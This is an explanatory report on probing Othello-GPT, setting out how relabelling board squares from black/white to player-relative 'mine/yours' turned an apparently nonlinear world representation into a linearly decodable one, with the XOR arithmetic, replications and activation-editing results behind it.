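# Redefining the encoded variable after a nonlinear probe result: when a linear representation is discovered and when it is only rescued

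## Probes, directions and the claim under test

A neural network turns an input into an output through intermediate lists of numbers called activations. To find out what the activations encode, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations alone. The encoded variable is the property that a researcher claims the activations represent.

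Researchers must choose which variable a probe looks for, and they can choose badly. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello and found that the simplest kind of probe did poorly at reading off which squares held black discs and which held white ones. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the network but changed the labels to "belongs to the player to move" and "belongs to the opponent". The same kind of probe then became almost perfectly accurate. This change is a recoding, which replaces one encoded variable with another that anyone can compute from the first plus some context, in this case whose turn it is. Judging how much the result supports the linear representation hypothesis, a popular idea about how networks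 store information, requires a fairly exact understanding of what a probe does and what the hypothesis claims.

### Activations, the residual stream and directions

The Othello network is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (pieces of text in a language model, moves in the Othello case) and converts each one into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the sequence to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position separately. If x is the vector at one position as it enters a layer, the layer does this:

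x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each component adds to x without overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Every layer takes its input from the stream through weighted sums and adds its result back in the same way (setting aside a normalisation step, which the paper folds into the neighbouring weights). The individual coordinates of the stream therefore have no special standing, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weight matrices to match would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. So anyone looking for content in the stream has to look at directions, which may involve all the coordinates.

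Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, spell out what it means for a feature to be a direction. By a feature they mean, loosely, an interpretable property of the input, and they admit that they have no definition they are confident in. A representation is linear if each feature i has its own direction aᵢ and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each scaled by the feature's value zᵢ:

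x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …

The features can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input, such as whether a text is sarcastic. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear. The paper adds that the same activations can count as linear or not, depending on which properties one chooses to call features.

There is reason to expect networks to work this way, because a layer begins by taking weighted sums. A single neuron in the next layer can therefore pick out a feature that has its own direction, while a feature in some curved or tangled form would need more steps. But a feature can have a direction without being easy to read, as Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) point out in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They use "linear representation" for the sum above, and "linear accessibility" for the existence of a probe vector bᵢ whose inner product with x returns zᵢ to within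 a small error. If at most k features are active at once, the number of dimensions a network needs grows in proportion to k, up to logarithmic factors, when any decoding method is allowed, but nearly with the square of k when the decoder must be linear. A network could therefore add up directions as the hypothesis says, and a linear probe could still fail because too many other features interfere with the reading. The direction that best reads a feature can also differ from the direction along which the network stores it. For example, the probe vector for "cat" has to be orthogonal to the stored direction for "happy", but the stored directions for "cat" and "happy" can overlap.

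### Two kinds of probe

A linear probe, in the form that Li and colleagues used, computes

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the activation vector and W is a table of weights with one row per answer. For an Othello square with three possible states and activations of 512 numbers, W has three rows of 512 weights. Each row gives a weighted sum of the activations, which is the score for one state, and the softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities. The researcher fits W on examples with known answers, without changing the network's own weights, and then measures accuracy on examples not used in the fitting.

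The nonlinear probe has one more stage:

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

W₂ forms weighted sums, called hidden units. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and W₁ combines the rest. This small change lets the probe do a good deal of computation itself.

Suppose activations store two yes-or-no properties, a and b, each as +1 or −1 along its own direction. A linear probe can read either property, but not whether the two agree. Any weighted sum of a and b, plus a constant, gives the two agreeing cases the same total score as the two disagreeing cases, so no threshold can separate the agreeing cases from the disagreeing ones. A nonlinear probe can do so with only two hidden units, since ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) equals 2 when the properties agree and 0 when they differ. Its accuracy would be perfect even if the network never compared a with b, because the probe makes the comparison itself.

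Success with a high-capacity probe is ambiguous because the probe may learn the task itself. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces this concern to Hewitt and Liang (2019), who proposed control tasks to separate the probe's contribution from the representation's. Others have since suggested reporting accuracy together with the probe's complexity or the amount of training data it needs. Conversely, a linear probe's failure does not show that the information is missing, since White and colleagues recovered syntactic structure more accurately with a nonlinear probe than with comparable linear ones.

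As a control, Li and colleagues ran both probes on a copy of the Othello network with random weights, where the nonlinear probe did hardly better than the linear one. This makes it unlikely that the nonlinear probe was working out the whole board from leftover traces of the moves. Training could still have put the information needed to work out the board into the activations, with the probe combining it. They also found that accuracy rose as they gave the probe more hidden units. This would happen if the probe were doing part of the computation, but also if it were faithfully reading a complicated code.

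### Decodable and used

Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, meaning that a feature becomes readable from the activations, from its use, meaning that the rest of the network relies on it to produce the output. High accuracy, even from a simple probe, is evidence of formation but doesn't establish use, because probing is "correlational, not causal", as Nanda and colleagues put it.

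Correlations of this kind are also easy to find. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out the sceptic's argument that any model that predicts the products of a complex process well will contain internal quantities that track variables in that process. Finding one such quantity doesn't yet show that the model uses it to represent anything.

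Researchers can go further with an intervention, in which they change the activations in the middle of a run, let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the output changes as the claimed encoding predicts. Beckmann and Queloz describe an example from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, in which Templeton and colleagues had found a direction that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the direction's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. This shows that the direction affects the output. But the test is blunt because the activation was so far outside its normal range, and the prediction it checks ("more talk of bridges") is loose. An intervention is more informative when the claimed encoding specifies exactly which outputs should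 change and which should stay the same.

### The hypothesis in its strong and weak forms

The usual statement of the linear representation hypothesis, that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space, goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, but its meaning has not settled as quickly. The speaker of *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and says the literature uses it to mean at least three distinct things. Park and colleagues, in the survey's summary, also distinguish three claims: that all the contrasting pairs for a concept (king and queen, man and woman) lie in a shared subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector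 can change it. The Othello dispute is mostly about the last two.

The claim is also ambiguous in scope. Smith (2024), in *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separated two readings. In Lee and colleagues' wording, the strong form holds that all features used by neural networks are represented by linear directions, and the weak form holds that some are. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, because finding many linear features is no evidence that all features are linear.

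The strong form can be refuted. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and that moving the hidden state around the circle predictably changes the model's answers. If the day of the week is one feature, this is a counterexample to the strong form, because a circle can't be represented by one direction. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, since its defenders can always reply that a feature which failed was not among the "some" it covers.

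Lee and colleagues therefore want claims about one feature at a time. In their definition, a researcher fixes the model, the location in it where the activations come from, the feature, and the set of inputs. The feature is linearly represented at that location if, for some weights W and constant b, Wx + b predicts it from the activation x with an average error below a stated tolerance. When predictions are scored as right or wrong, this means that a linear probe reaches a stated accuracy, and this report uses "linearly decodable" in that sense from here on. A recoding changes only the feature and keeps the model, location and inputs the same.

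### Othello and Othello-GPT

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs of their own colour on an 8-by-8 board, and each tries to have the majority of discs at the end. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and Black moves first. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. All the trapped discs flip to the mover's colour.

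A disc can change colour twice in the first two moves. Black plays on C5, trapping the white disc on D5 between C5 and the black disc on E5, so D5 turns black. White answers on C6, trapping D5 on the diagonal between C6 and the white disc on E4, so D5 turns white again. An occupied square never becomes empty, but its colour depends on the whole game so far.

Othello-GPT, the network that Li and colleagues built, sees none of this. It has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, and activations of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary consists of 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre. A token carries no colour, so whose disc it stands for depends on the move's place in the sequence. The researchers started from random weights and trained the network on one task, predicting the next move from the moves so far. They never showed it a board, gave it no rules, and did not tell it which squares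 were neighbours. The version that most later work examines learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, which contain no strategy to imitate. (A second version learned from championship games.)

On games it had not seen, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorizing whole games cannot explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained a new network without the games that opened on C5, a quarter of the game tree, its error rate was still only 0.02%. The natural explanation is that the network keeps some internal record of the board. Othello is a good place to look for one because a short program can compute the true state of every square after every move. Interventions can also be tested more precisely than in the Golden Gate test, because if researchers alter the activations so that a probe reads one disc as flipped,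 the rules determine exactly which moves the network should now predict.

The rules do not determine how to label a disc. Absolute coding labels it black or white, as a spectator would, while player-relative coding labels it mine or yours, from the viewpoint of the player to move. Nanda and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary network that models physics perfectly and contains a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two bodies. One could call that a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. Smith was warier of this freedom. In a comment under his essay, he wrote that a vaguer definition of "feature" could rescue the hypothesis he was criticising, and he called that a common move. When a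 linear probe fails for one variable and succeeds for a redefined one, researchers may have learned something about the network, or they may only have shielded the hypothesis.

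## The Othello case, from nonlinear to linear

Li and colleagues used absolute coding. At every layer, they trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify the square as black, white or empty from the activations at the latest move. They did not probe for the simpler property of whether a square is occupied. A square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its token has appeared in the sequence, which a weighted sum of the inputs can detect.

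### Probing for black and white

They fitted the probes on 80% of the examples and measured errors on the other 20%. Slightly more than half of the squares were empty, so a probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Each row of the table gives the error rates, in percent, for probes trained on one layer's output.

| Layer | Linear, random games | Nonlinear, random games | Linear, championship games | Nonlinear, championship games |
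|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 24.2 | 12.8 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 23.8 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 23.7 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 23.6 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 23.8 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 24.3 | 12.4 |

On the network trained on random games, the linear probe's error never fell below 20.4%, or about 13 wrong squares per board. This was only about six percentage points better than the best linear result on an untrained copy. The nonlinear probe's error fell to 1.7%, or about one wrong square per board. Chance variation can't explain the gap, because when Li and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds, no error rate had a standard deviation above 0.1 percentage points.

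The nonlinear probe had a higher error rate on the championship network, 9.4% at best. That network's top prediction was also illegal more often, 5.17% of the time.

### Editing the board through the nonlinear probe

To find out whether the network used what the nonlinear probe was reading, Li and colleagues changed the activations and watched the predictions. Suppose E6 holds a white disc and the researchers want the network to continue as if it were black. They take the activation vector x at the latest move, run the probe on it, and calculate the loss L, which measures how far the probe's answer is from the board they want, B′. Then they move x a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

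x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p is the probe and α sets the size of the step. This is the gradient descent normally used to train a probe's weights, except that it updates the activations and keeps the weights fixed. After several steps, the probe classifies E6 as holding a black disc.

One edit isn't enough, because the next layer also draws on activations from earlier moves, which still carry information about the original board. In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's old colour. They edited again after each layer until the last, and the new colour remained in the later layers. Starting at the fourth layer worked best.

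Li and colleagues scored each edit by the number of errors in the network's predicted moves. If the edited board allows N legal moves, the score takes the network's N most probable moves and counts the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. They ran 1,000 cases in which the edited board could arise in a real game and another 1,000 in which it couldn't. The edited predictions averaged 0.12 errors on the possible boards and 0.06 on the impossible ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 for the unedited predictions scored against the same boards. The impossible boards are the harder test, since none of them can have appeared in training.

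Li and colleagues also edited a position one square at a time and recorded how much each edit changed the probability of the network's original top move. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal.

### Why they called the representation nonlinear

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way", because the linear probe did little better on the trained network than on an untrained one, while the nonlinear probe read the board almost perfectly. Edits made through the nonlinear probe also changed the network's predictions as the rules required, so the probe seemed to have found something the network used. Without those edits, the contrast between the probes could have meant that the nonlinear probe was computing the board state itself.

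However, the edits couldn't determine how the network represented the board. The player to move is fixed in any given position, so if Black is to move, turning a white disc black is the same change as turning one of "yours" into one of "mine", and it makes the same moves legal. If the network encoded the board in player-relative terms, a gradient edit aimed at "black" could therefore succeed by altering that encoding. The test showed that the activations the probe reads affect the output, but it did not distinguish a nonlinear code for black and white from a code for another variable that the probe was converting into black and white.

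### The same network with new labels

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda describes a project of about 20 hours on this puzzle. He noticed that the colours one neuron responded to swapped between odd and even moves, so he separated the positions with Black to move from those with White to move. He trained a linear probe on each group, still using the labels black, white and empty, and both probes were close to perfect.

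The two probes were nearly identical except that the sign was reversed. For each square, Nanda subtracted the probe's direction for "white" from its direction for "black", and the results for Black's turns and White's turns pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. When he applied the Black-to-move probe to White's turns and swapped the colours in its predictions, it still did fairly well, though less well in the corners. So one direction per square could work for the whole game if it represented "mine or theirs".

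These first results were rough, as Nanda acknowledged. He left out the first and last five moves of each game, which made his task easier than the original, and measured accuracy on only 100 games. He also tried editing the activations by reversing them along a square's direction after one of the middle layers. This changed the predicted moves in the cases he tried, but he had to adjust the strength of the edit and, in one case, the layer. Newly legal moves tended to stay less probable than moves that had been legal all along. He called the edits the weakest part of the work.

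Nanda and colleagues then systematically fitted one linear probe per layer on all moves, counting black discs as "mine" on odd moves and white discs as "mine" on even ones. They had 3.5 million games available for fitting, but the probes stopped improving after about 100,000 examples. They tested the probes on 1,000 further games and report both kinds of black/white probe for comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent and uses the paper's layer numbers.

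| Layer | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

With the new labels, the linear probe reaches 99% in the middle of the network and beats the nonlinear black/white probe in every row.

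### Two oddities in the numbers

The two papers report different accuracies for the linear black/white probe on the same network. Li and colleagues' lowest error was 20.4%, an accuracy of 79.6%, while Nanda and colleagues never got above 75.0%. The papers may have used different mixtures of positions. Empty squares made up 52.95% of Li and colleagues' examples, but would average only about 46% over every position in a full 60-move game, so their examples seem to overrepresent the early game. Early positions have more empty squares, and their discs have had fewer chances to flip, both of which should help a weak probe. It is unclear whether this explains the whole gap of roughly five points, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because both accuracies are far below 99%.

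The player-relative column has a stranger problem at layer 0, which in the paper's notation is the embedding, before any attention head has run. The vector there contains only the latest move and its place in the sequence. The black/white probes score 62.2% and 63.4%, about what one would expect from so little information, since a rule that ignores the network and guesses each square's most common state at that point in the game scores 61.8%. The player-relative probe is reported to score 90.9% from the same vector. New labels can't help that much, because at a given move number "mine" and "yours" are just other names for black and white. Someone who knows only the latest move and its number can guess equally well with either pair.

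The paper's 90.9% accuracy for classifying squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" also conflicts with its other figures. The paper reports that the probe distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy at the embedding and 98.9% after the first layer's attention heads. Every correct three-way answer also correctly identifies whether the square is occupied, so the three-way accuracy shouldn't exceed the two-way accuracy, but 90.9% is well above 76.8%.

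The likely explanation is that the player-relative column is off by one layer, so its top entry shows the output of the first layer. A separate replication, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023), supports this. It trained its own eight-layer network on random games and numbered the layers from 1 to 8. Its player-relative accuracies were 90.8, 94.8, 97.1, 98.3, 99.1, 99.5, 99.5 and 99.5%. In order, these are all within 0.1 points of the figures that Nanda and colleagues list under 0 to 7. The black/white columns seem to be aligned correctly, since the nonlinear probe's 88.6% at layer 1 is almost the same as the 88.7% that Li and colleagues' error rate implies for the first layer.

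Moving the player-relative column down by one row weakens the result slightly. Accuracy reaches 99% after five layers instead of four, and the linear probe's lead over the nonlinear one at the first layer shrinks from 6.2 points to 2.3. But the linear probe still leads by at least 0.7 points at every layer where the two can be compared.

### Editing by adding a vector

Nanda and colleagues could now edit the board much more simply. The linear probe provides a direction d for each state of each square, and the edit adds that direction to the residual stream at every layer:

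x′ = x + αd

They add a square's "mine" direction to turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the mover's. They add the square's "empty" direction to remove a disc, a kind of edit Li and colleagues had not tried.

They kept the earlier scoring method and used 1,000 test cases. When they flipped a disc's colour, adding the vector left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.723 with no edit. When they erased a disc, the averages were 0.02 for the vector, 0.11 for the gradient method and 2.73 with no edit. The difference for flipping is about 20 errors over the whole test, which is too small to call the vector method better at it. The vector method has a larger advantage for erasing, with roughly 20 errors in total against 110.

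The match matters more than the small differences because vector addition is much more constrained than gradient descent, which calculates a new change for every position and could reach the desired reading in a different way each time. The vector for "mine" on E6 at a given layer is the same in every game and on every turn, whichever colour is moving. If the later layers did not read the state of E6 along roughly that direction, it is hard to see why adding the vector would produce the right set of legal moves. The method also worked in the second half of the game, where it averaged 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit.

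The linear edits are simple in form, but like the gradient method's edits, they have to be made at several layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this is because information from earlier layers survives in the residual stream, or because the network compensates for a change to one of its parts.

### Replications

Hazineh and colleagues found the same result in their own networks, so it doesn't depend on one set of trained weights. Their black/white linear probe scored between 74.9% and 75.8%, close to Nanda and colleagues' figure. They also trained smaller networks, down to one layer with one attention head, which still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear player-relative probe read the board from the first layer's output about equally well in networks with one, four and eight layers.

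Their editing experiment instead compared two possible next moves from the same position. They gave the network the game with the second move, edited the activations at one layer to match the board after the first move, and checked whether the resulting predictions resembled those that followed the first move. Averaged over 50 games, the edit worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, although the probe was close to its most accurate there. It also failed in the one-layer network, while a network with four layers and one head behaved much like the full-sized one.

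Hazineh and colleagues conclude that shallow networks contain a linear record of the board but don't use it, and that the full network completes the record in its middle layers and uses the information there. Edits in the last layers could also fail because later layers are needed to turn the new board into new moves. Li and colleagues had already given this explanation for their poor results from editing only the deepest layers. It may also apply to the one-layer network, which has no later layer to process an edit. Under either explanation, a linear probe can be very accurate at some layer even if changing the activations there doesn't change the output.

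Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) reproduced the high accuracy in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They trained a linear probe for each square on activations from the sixth of the network's eight layers, using 50,000 games, and reached 99.4% on 10,000 others. They then deleted the probes' directions from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. These scored 33%, which they describe as no better than random and take as evidence that the network holds no second copy of the board. This is puzzling because always answering "empty" would normally score higher. Unless they balanced the three classes, something other than missing information must have lowered the new probes' score.

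In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) removed a small source of error in the labels. A player with no legal move must pass, but the games they used don't mark passes, so the same colour moves twice in a row. Labels based on odd and even moves would then swap "mine" and "yours" across the whole board. Cao and colleagues replayed every game to work out whose turn it was. On 1,000 unseen games, their linear probe scored 99.40, 99.48 and 99.43% after the last three layers. The earlier result therefore didn't depend on the odd/even shortcut.

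*How High Is 0.6?*, by the independent researcher Pranjal Garg (2026), estimates how much of that accuracy is possible without any knowledge of the flips. Classifiers that knew who had placed each disc, but never simulated a flip, got 80% of squares right under black/white labels and 81% under player-relative labels. The linear black/white probe got only 74% in this test, so its score is no evidence that it picks up any information about flips. The linear player-relative probe reached 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the no-flip score and perfect accuracy. Garg's nonlinear black/white probe closed only 45% of its gap, which works out to about 89% accuracy. This is well below the figures in both original papers, and it suggests that the nonlinear result depends more than the linear one on how the probe is built and trained.

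Some recent work supports the broader claim that such networks model the board, but does not test the change of labels. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and compared their internal layouts of the board, which matched by up to 99%. They did not probe for disc colour. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), two of whom were Li's original co-authors, build on the new coding in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. They take it as established that the board is linearly decodable from the mover's viewpoint, and ask what the directions for different squares have in common. Cao and colleagues tried the kind of probe that Lee and colleagues propose, which describes squares and disc states separately and then combines them. It scored 99.20%, against 99.37% for the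 ordinary linear probe, and used 58% as many parameters as that probe.

### What the second paper changed

Nanda and colleagues write that their results "do not contradict" those of Li and colleagues, which is true of the measurements. The linear black/white probe failed again when Nanda and colleagues, Hazineh and colleagues, and Garg tested it. The nonlinear probe still recovers black and white from the network, so the information is there. The simpler edits also strengthen the evidence that Othello-GPT keeps a record of the board and uses it to predict moves.

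The second paper overturned the conclusion that the board's representation is inherently nonlinear. A linear probe decodes the whole board almost perfectly, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can recover every disc's colour from its output. The original conclusion relied on the probe's failure to decode black and white. That failure shows that the board has no simple linear form only if a representation of the board must encode discs as black or white.

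This removed an apparent counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Nanda had expected linear codes before he began, but he thought the success of the gradient edits was moderate evidence against this. He also reports that two other researchers had disagreed beforehand. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who later co-wrote the paper with the linear result, thought the network had learned a genuinely nonlinear one. Olah was right, but his prediction, as Nanda reports it, didn't specify which variable the linear representation would encode.

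## Why the wrong variable makes a linear code look nonlinear

Suppose Othello-GPT stores whether the disc on a square belongs to the player to move and which colour that player has, each along its own direction. Olah's guess that the underlying representation is linear would then be right. But a linear probe for black and white would fail and a nonlinear one would succeed, because the disc's colour is the product of the two stored values when each is coded as +1 or −1.

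### Four cases and no dividing line

Let s be the absolute label, +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Let p be the turn variable, +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The player-relative label is r = s × p, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Since p × p = 1, it follows that s = r × p.

| r | p | s = r × p |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (mine) | +1 (Black to move) | +1 (black) |
| +1 (mine) | −1 (White to move) | −1 (white) |
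| −1 (yours) | +1 (Black to move) | −1 (white) |
| −1 (yours) | −1 (White to move) | +1 (black) |

If we plot r on one axis and p on the other, the four cases form the corners of a square, with the black discs at two opposite corners and the white discs at the other two. A linear probe given only r and p has to separate them with a straight line, which is impossible because both pairs of corners have the same midpoint. A disc is white when exactly one of "mine" and "Black to move" is true, so this is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, the standard example of a problem that no linear classifier can solve.

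A line can still get three of the four corners right, which would be 75% accuracy on colour if all four were equally common. A trained probe usually does worse than that, because r on its own carries no information about s. Writing E for the average over positions, the covariance of the two labels is

cov(s, r) = E[s × r] − E[s] E[r] = E[p] − E[s] E[r]

If each player is to move in half of the positions, E[p] is zero. If the square is also black as often as it is white, E[s] is zero, and so is the covariance. By the same argument, s and p are uncorrelated when "mine" and "yours" are equally common.

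Researchers usually train probes by minimising cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. When s is uncorrelated with both r and p, a linear probe minimises this loss by giving both zero weight and assigning every disc a 50% chance of being black. A line that classified three corners correctly would misclassify every disc at the fourth, and the added loss there would outweigh the reduction at the other three.

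A real probe reads 512 numbers, not two, but the extra ones may not help. For any other feature z that is related to r in the same way on Black's turns as on White's, such as whether a neighbouring disc is "mine", the average of s × z over Black's turns cancels the average over White's turns. Knowing the rest of the board from the mover's viewpoint therefore doesn't rescue the linear probe.

### How two hidden units recover the colour

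The nonlinear probe needs only the construction from the earlier example of two properties that agree or disagree:

s = ReLU(r + p) + ReLU(−r − p) − 1

Subtracting 1 turns the sum's two values, 2 and 0, into the labels +1 and −1. If the network marks an empty square with r = 0, the formula gives 0, so the same two units can distinguish all three labels.

Nanda speculated that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had learned to read "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour" and take their XOR. He considered taking one of the original probes apart to see how it worked, but decided it would be too much trouble.

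The accuracies give some indirect support. If the nonlinear probe computes s from r and p, its accuracy should rise from layer to layer as r becomes easier to read, and should not exceed that of a good probe for r. In Nanda and colleagues' results, once the misaligned column is shifted, the nonlinear black/white probe improves along with the linear player-relative probe and never exceeds its accuracy.

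This explanation fits less well with the finding that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes kept improving as they gained hidden units, since two units should be enough for one square. Perhaps the stored values of r and p are noisy because other features overlap with them, and extra units help reduce the noise. Small networks also often get stuck when trained on XOR with barely enough units to solve it, which might be why Garg's nonlinear probe reached only about 89%.

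### Where the 75% plateau comes from

A linear probe that can't recover colour can still identify which squares are empty. Nanda and colleagues traced this to the attention heads in the first layer, which copy earlier moves forward and so give each later position a record of the squares already played. For each square, they compared what a head writes after a move there with the direction that their probe uses for "empty". The average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions, so "empty" is close to "not yet played".

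If the probe identifies every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc by coin toss, its accuracy is

(share of squares that are empty) + ½ × (share that are occupied)

Li and colleagues give 52.95% as the result of always guessing "empty", and a footnote treats this as the accuracy of that guess. With 53% of squares empty, the formula gives 0.53 + 0.47/2, or about 76%.

However, the footnote has probably swapped accuracy and error. After t moves, a board has 60 − t empty squares. The average over the 59 positions from which the network predicts a next move in a full game is 30 empty squares out of 64, or 46.9%. Always guessing "empty" would then be wrong 53.1% of the time, which is almost exactly the published figure. That figure also appears in the main text right after a statement that the results are error rates. With 47% of squares empty, the formula gives 0.47 + 0.53/2, or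 73.5%. On this reading, Li and colleagues' examples did not overrepresent the early game, and the gap of about five points between the two papers' linear probes needs another explanation.

Either way, the prediction is close to the 74% to 76% accuracy that Nanda and colleagues, Hazineh and colleagues, and Garg measured with linear black/white probes on the layers' outputs. It is further from Li and colleagues' best result of 79.6%. If 47% of squares are empty and the probe finds them all, an overall accuracy of 75% means it gets the colour right for 53% of discs, and 79.6% means about 62%.

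The linear probe does better than a coin toss partly because whose turn it is gives a weak clue to a disc's colour. Every move adds a disc of the mover's colour and flips at least one more to it, so the player who has just moved tends to hold more of the board. "Yours" is therefore slightly more common than "mine". It is unclear whether this could account for Li and colleagues' 62%.

From the first layer to the seventh, the player-relative probe's accuracy rose from about 91% to over 99%, while the linear black/white probe's accuracy changed by less than a point. The network's record of who owns each disc became more accurate, but the black/white probe gained almost nothing from this because it could not multiply by p.

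### Why an untrained network scores almost as well

Li and colleagues found that a linear probe of a network with random weights misclassified 26.7% to 28.9% of squares. The lowest of these error rates is 0.2 percentage points above the 26.5% that the coin-toss calculation predicts when 47% of squares are empty.

A network with random weights still retains information about which squares are empty. Each move token has its own embedding, and the attention heads mix earlier embeddings into later positions, though haphazardly. With only 60 tokens and 512 dimensions, a linear probe can usually recover which embeddings went into the mixture. The network also still encodes the position in the sequence, which determines whose turn it is. But an untrained network hasn't learned to compute which discs have flipped, so r is missing.

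This accounts for both of Li and colleagues' comparisons. The linear probe scores about the same on the two networks because in both it mostly detects whether a square is empty. The nonlinear probe could combine r with p in the trained network, but the random network has no r, and there the nonlinear probe improved on the linear one by only 1.2 to 2.5 points.

Li and colleagues called the comparison between the random and trained networks the key one. For the nonlinear probe it was a good control. For the linear probe it could not distinguish a network that had learned nothing about colour from one that had learned it perfectly in player-relative terms. (Nanda and colleagues' own figures for a random network can't settle the matter, because at 34% to 37% they are below what a constant guess of "empty" would score.)

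### Splitting the data by context

The arithmetic also suggests that when a linear probe fails in other cases, researchers can test whether a context variable is flipping the sign of the code by holding that variable fixed. Here, s = r on Black's turns, when p = +1, and s = −r on White's turns, when p = −1. A direction that points towards "black" in one half of the data therefore points towards "white" in the other, and the two nearly cancel when a probe is trained on both halves.

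If this is right, a linear probe trained on each half should succeed, the two probes should use opposite directions, and each should work on the other half once its answers are swapped. All three held for Nanda's probes for odd and even moves, although the swapped answers were less accurate in the corners. He trained the probes on the output of layer 6, but he could also use their directions to read the board well at layer 4, and less well at layers 3 and 7, so the directions were not specific to layer 6. His notes from just before the experiment include a rough version of the diagnosis, that training one probe across both players' moves "breaks things in a way that needs smth non-linear to patch".

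If both probes still fail, either the researchers have split the data by the wrong context or the variable has no linear code within either half. Splitting by something irrelevant, such as a coin toss, would leave Black's and White's turns mixed in each half, so the probes would still fail. If both probes succeed but their directions are unrelated, the network may use a separate code in each context, and changing the variable's sign will not merge the two.

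High accuracy within each part does not by itself show that the code is linear. Two linear probes and a rule for choosing between them make up a nonlinear classifier, because the rule has the same effect as multiplying by p. Finer splits also make high accuracy easier to achieve, and if every part contained only one position, a constant probe in each would be perfect. The reversal is the important evidence in the Othello case because it means that one set of weights and a change of sign can replace both probes.

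### Why the network could have stored black and white as well

The arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee that the probe fails. A network could store r and p and also represent s along a separate direction, and linear probes could then read all three.

Two dimensions aren't enough for this. There are 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two yes-or-no variables, and a commenter on Sam Marks's 2024 post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* pointed out that straight lines can compute at most 14 of them, however the four cases are arranged in a plane. The missing pair is "black" and "white" if the axes are r and p, and "mine" and "yours" if they are s and p. So a network that stored absolute colour and the turn would have produced the opposite result, with the linear probe succeeding for black and white and failing for the player-relative labels. But Othello-GPT has 512 dimensions,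 so it had room for a third direction per square.

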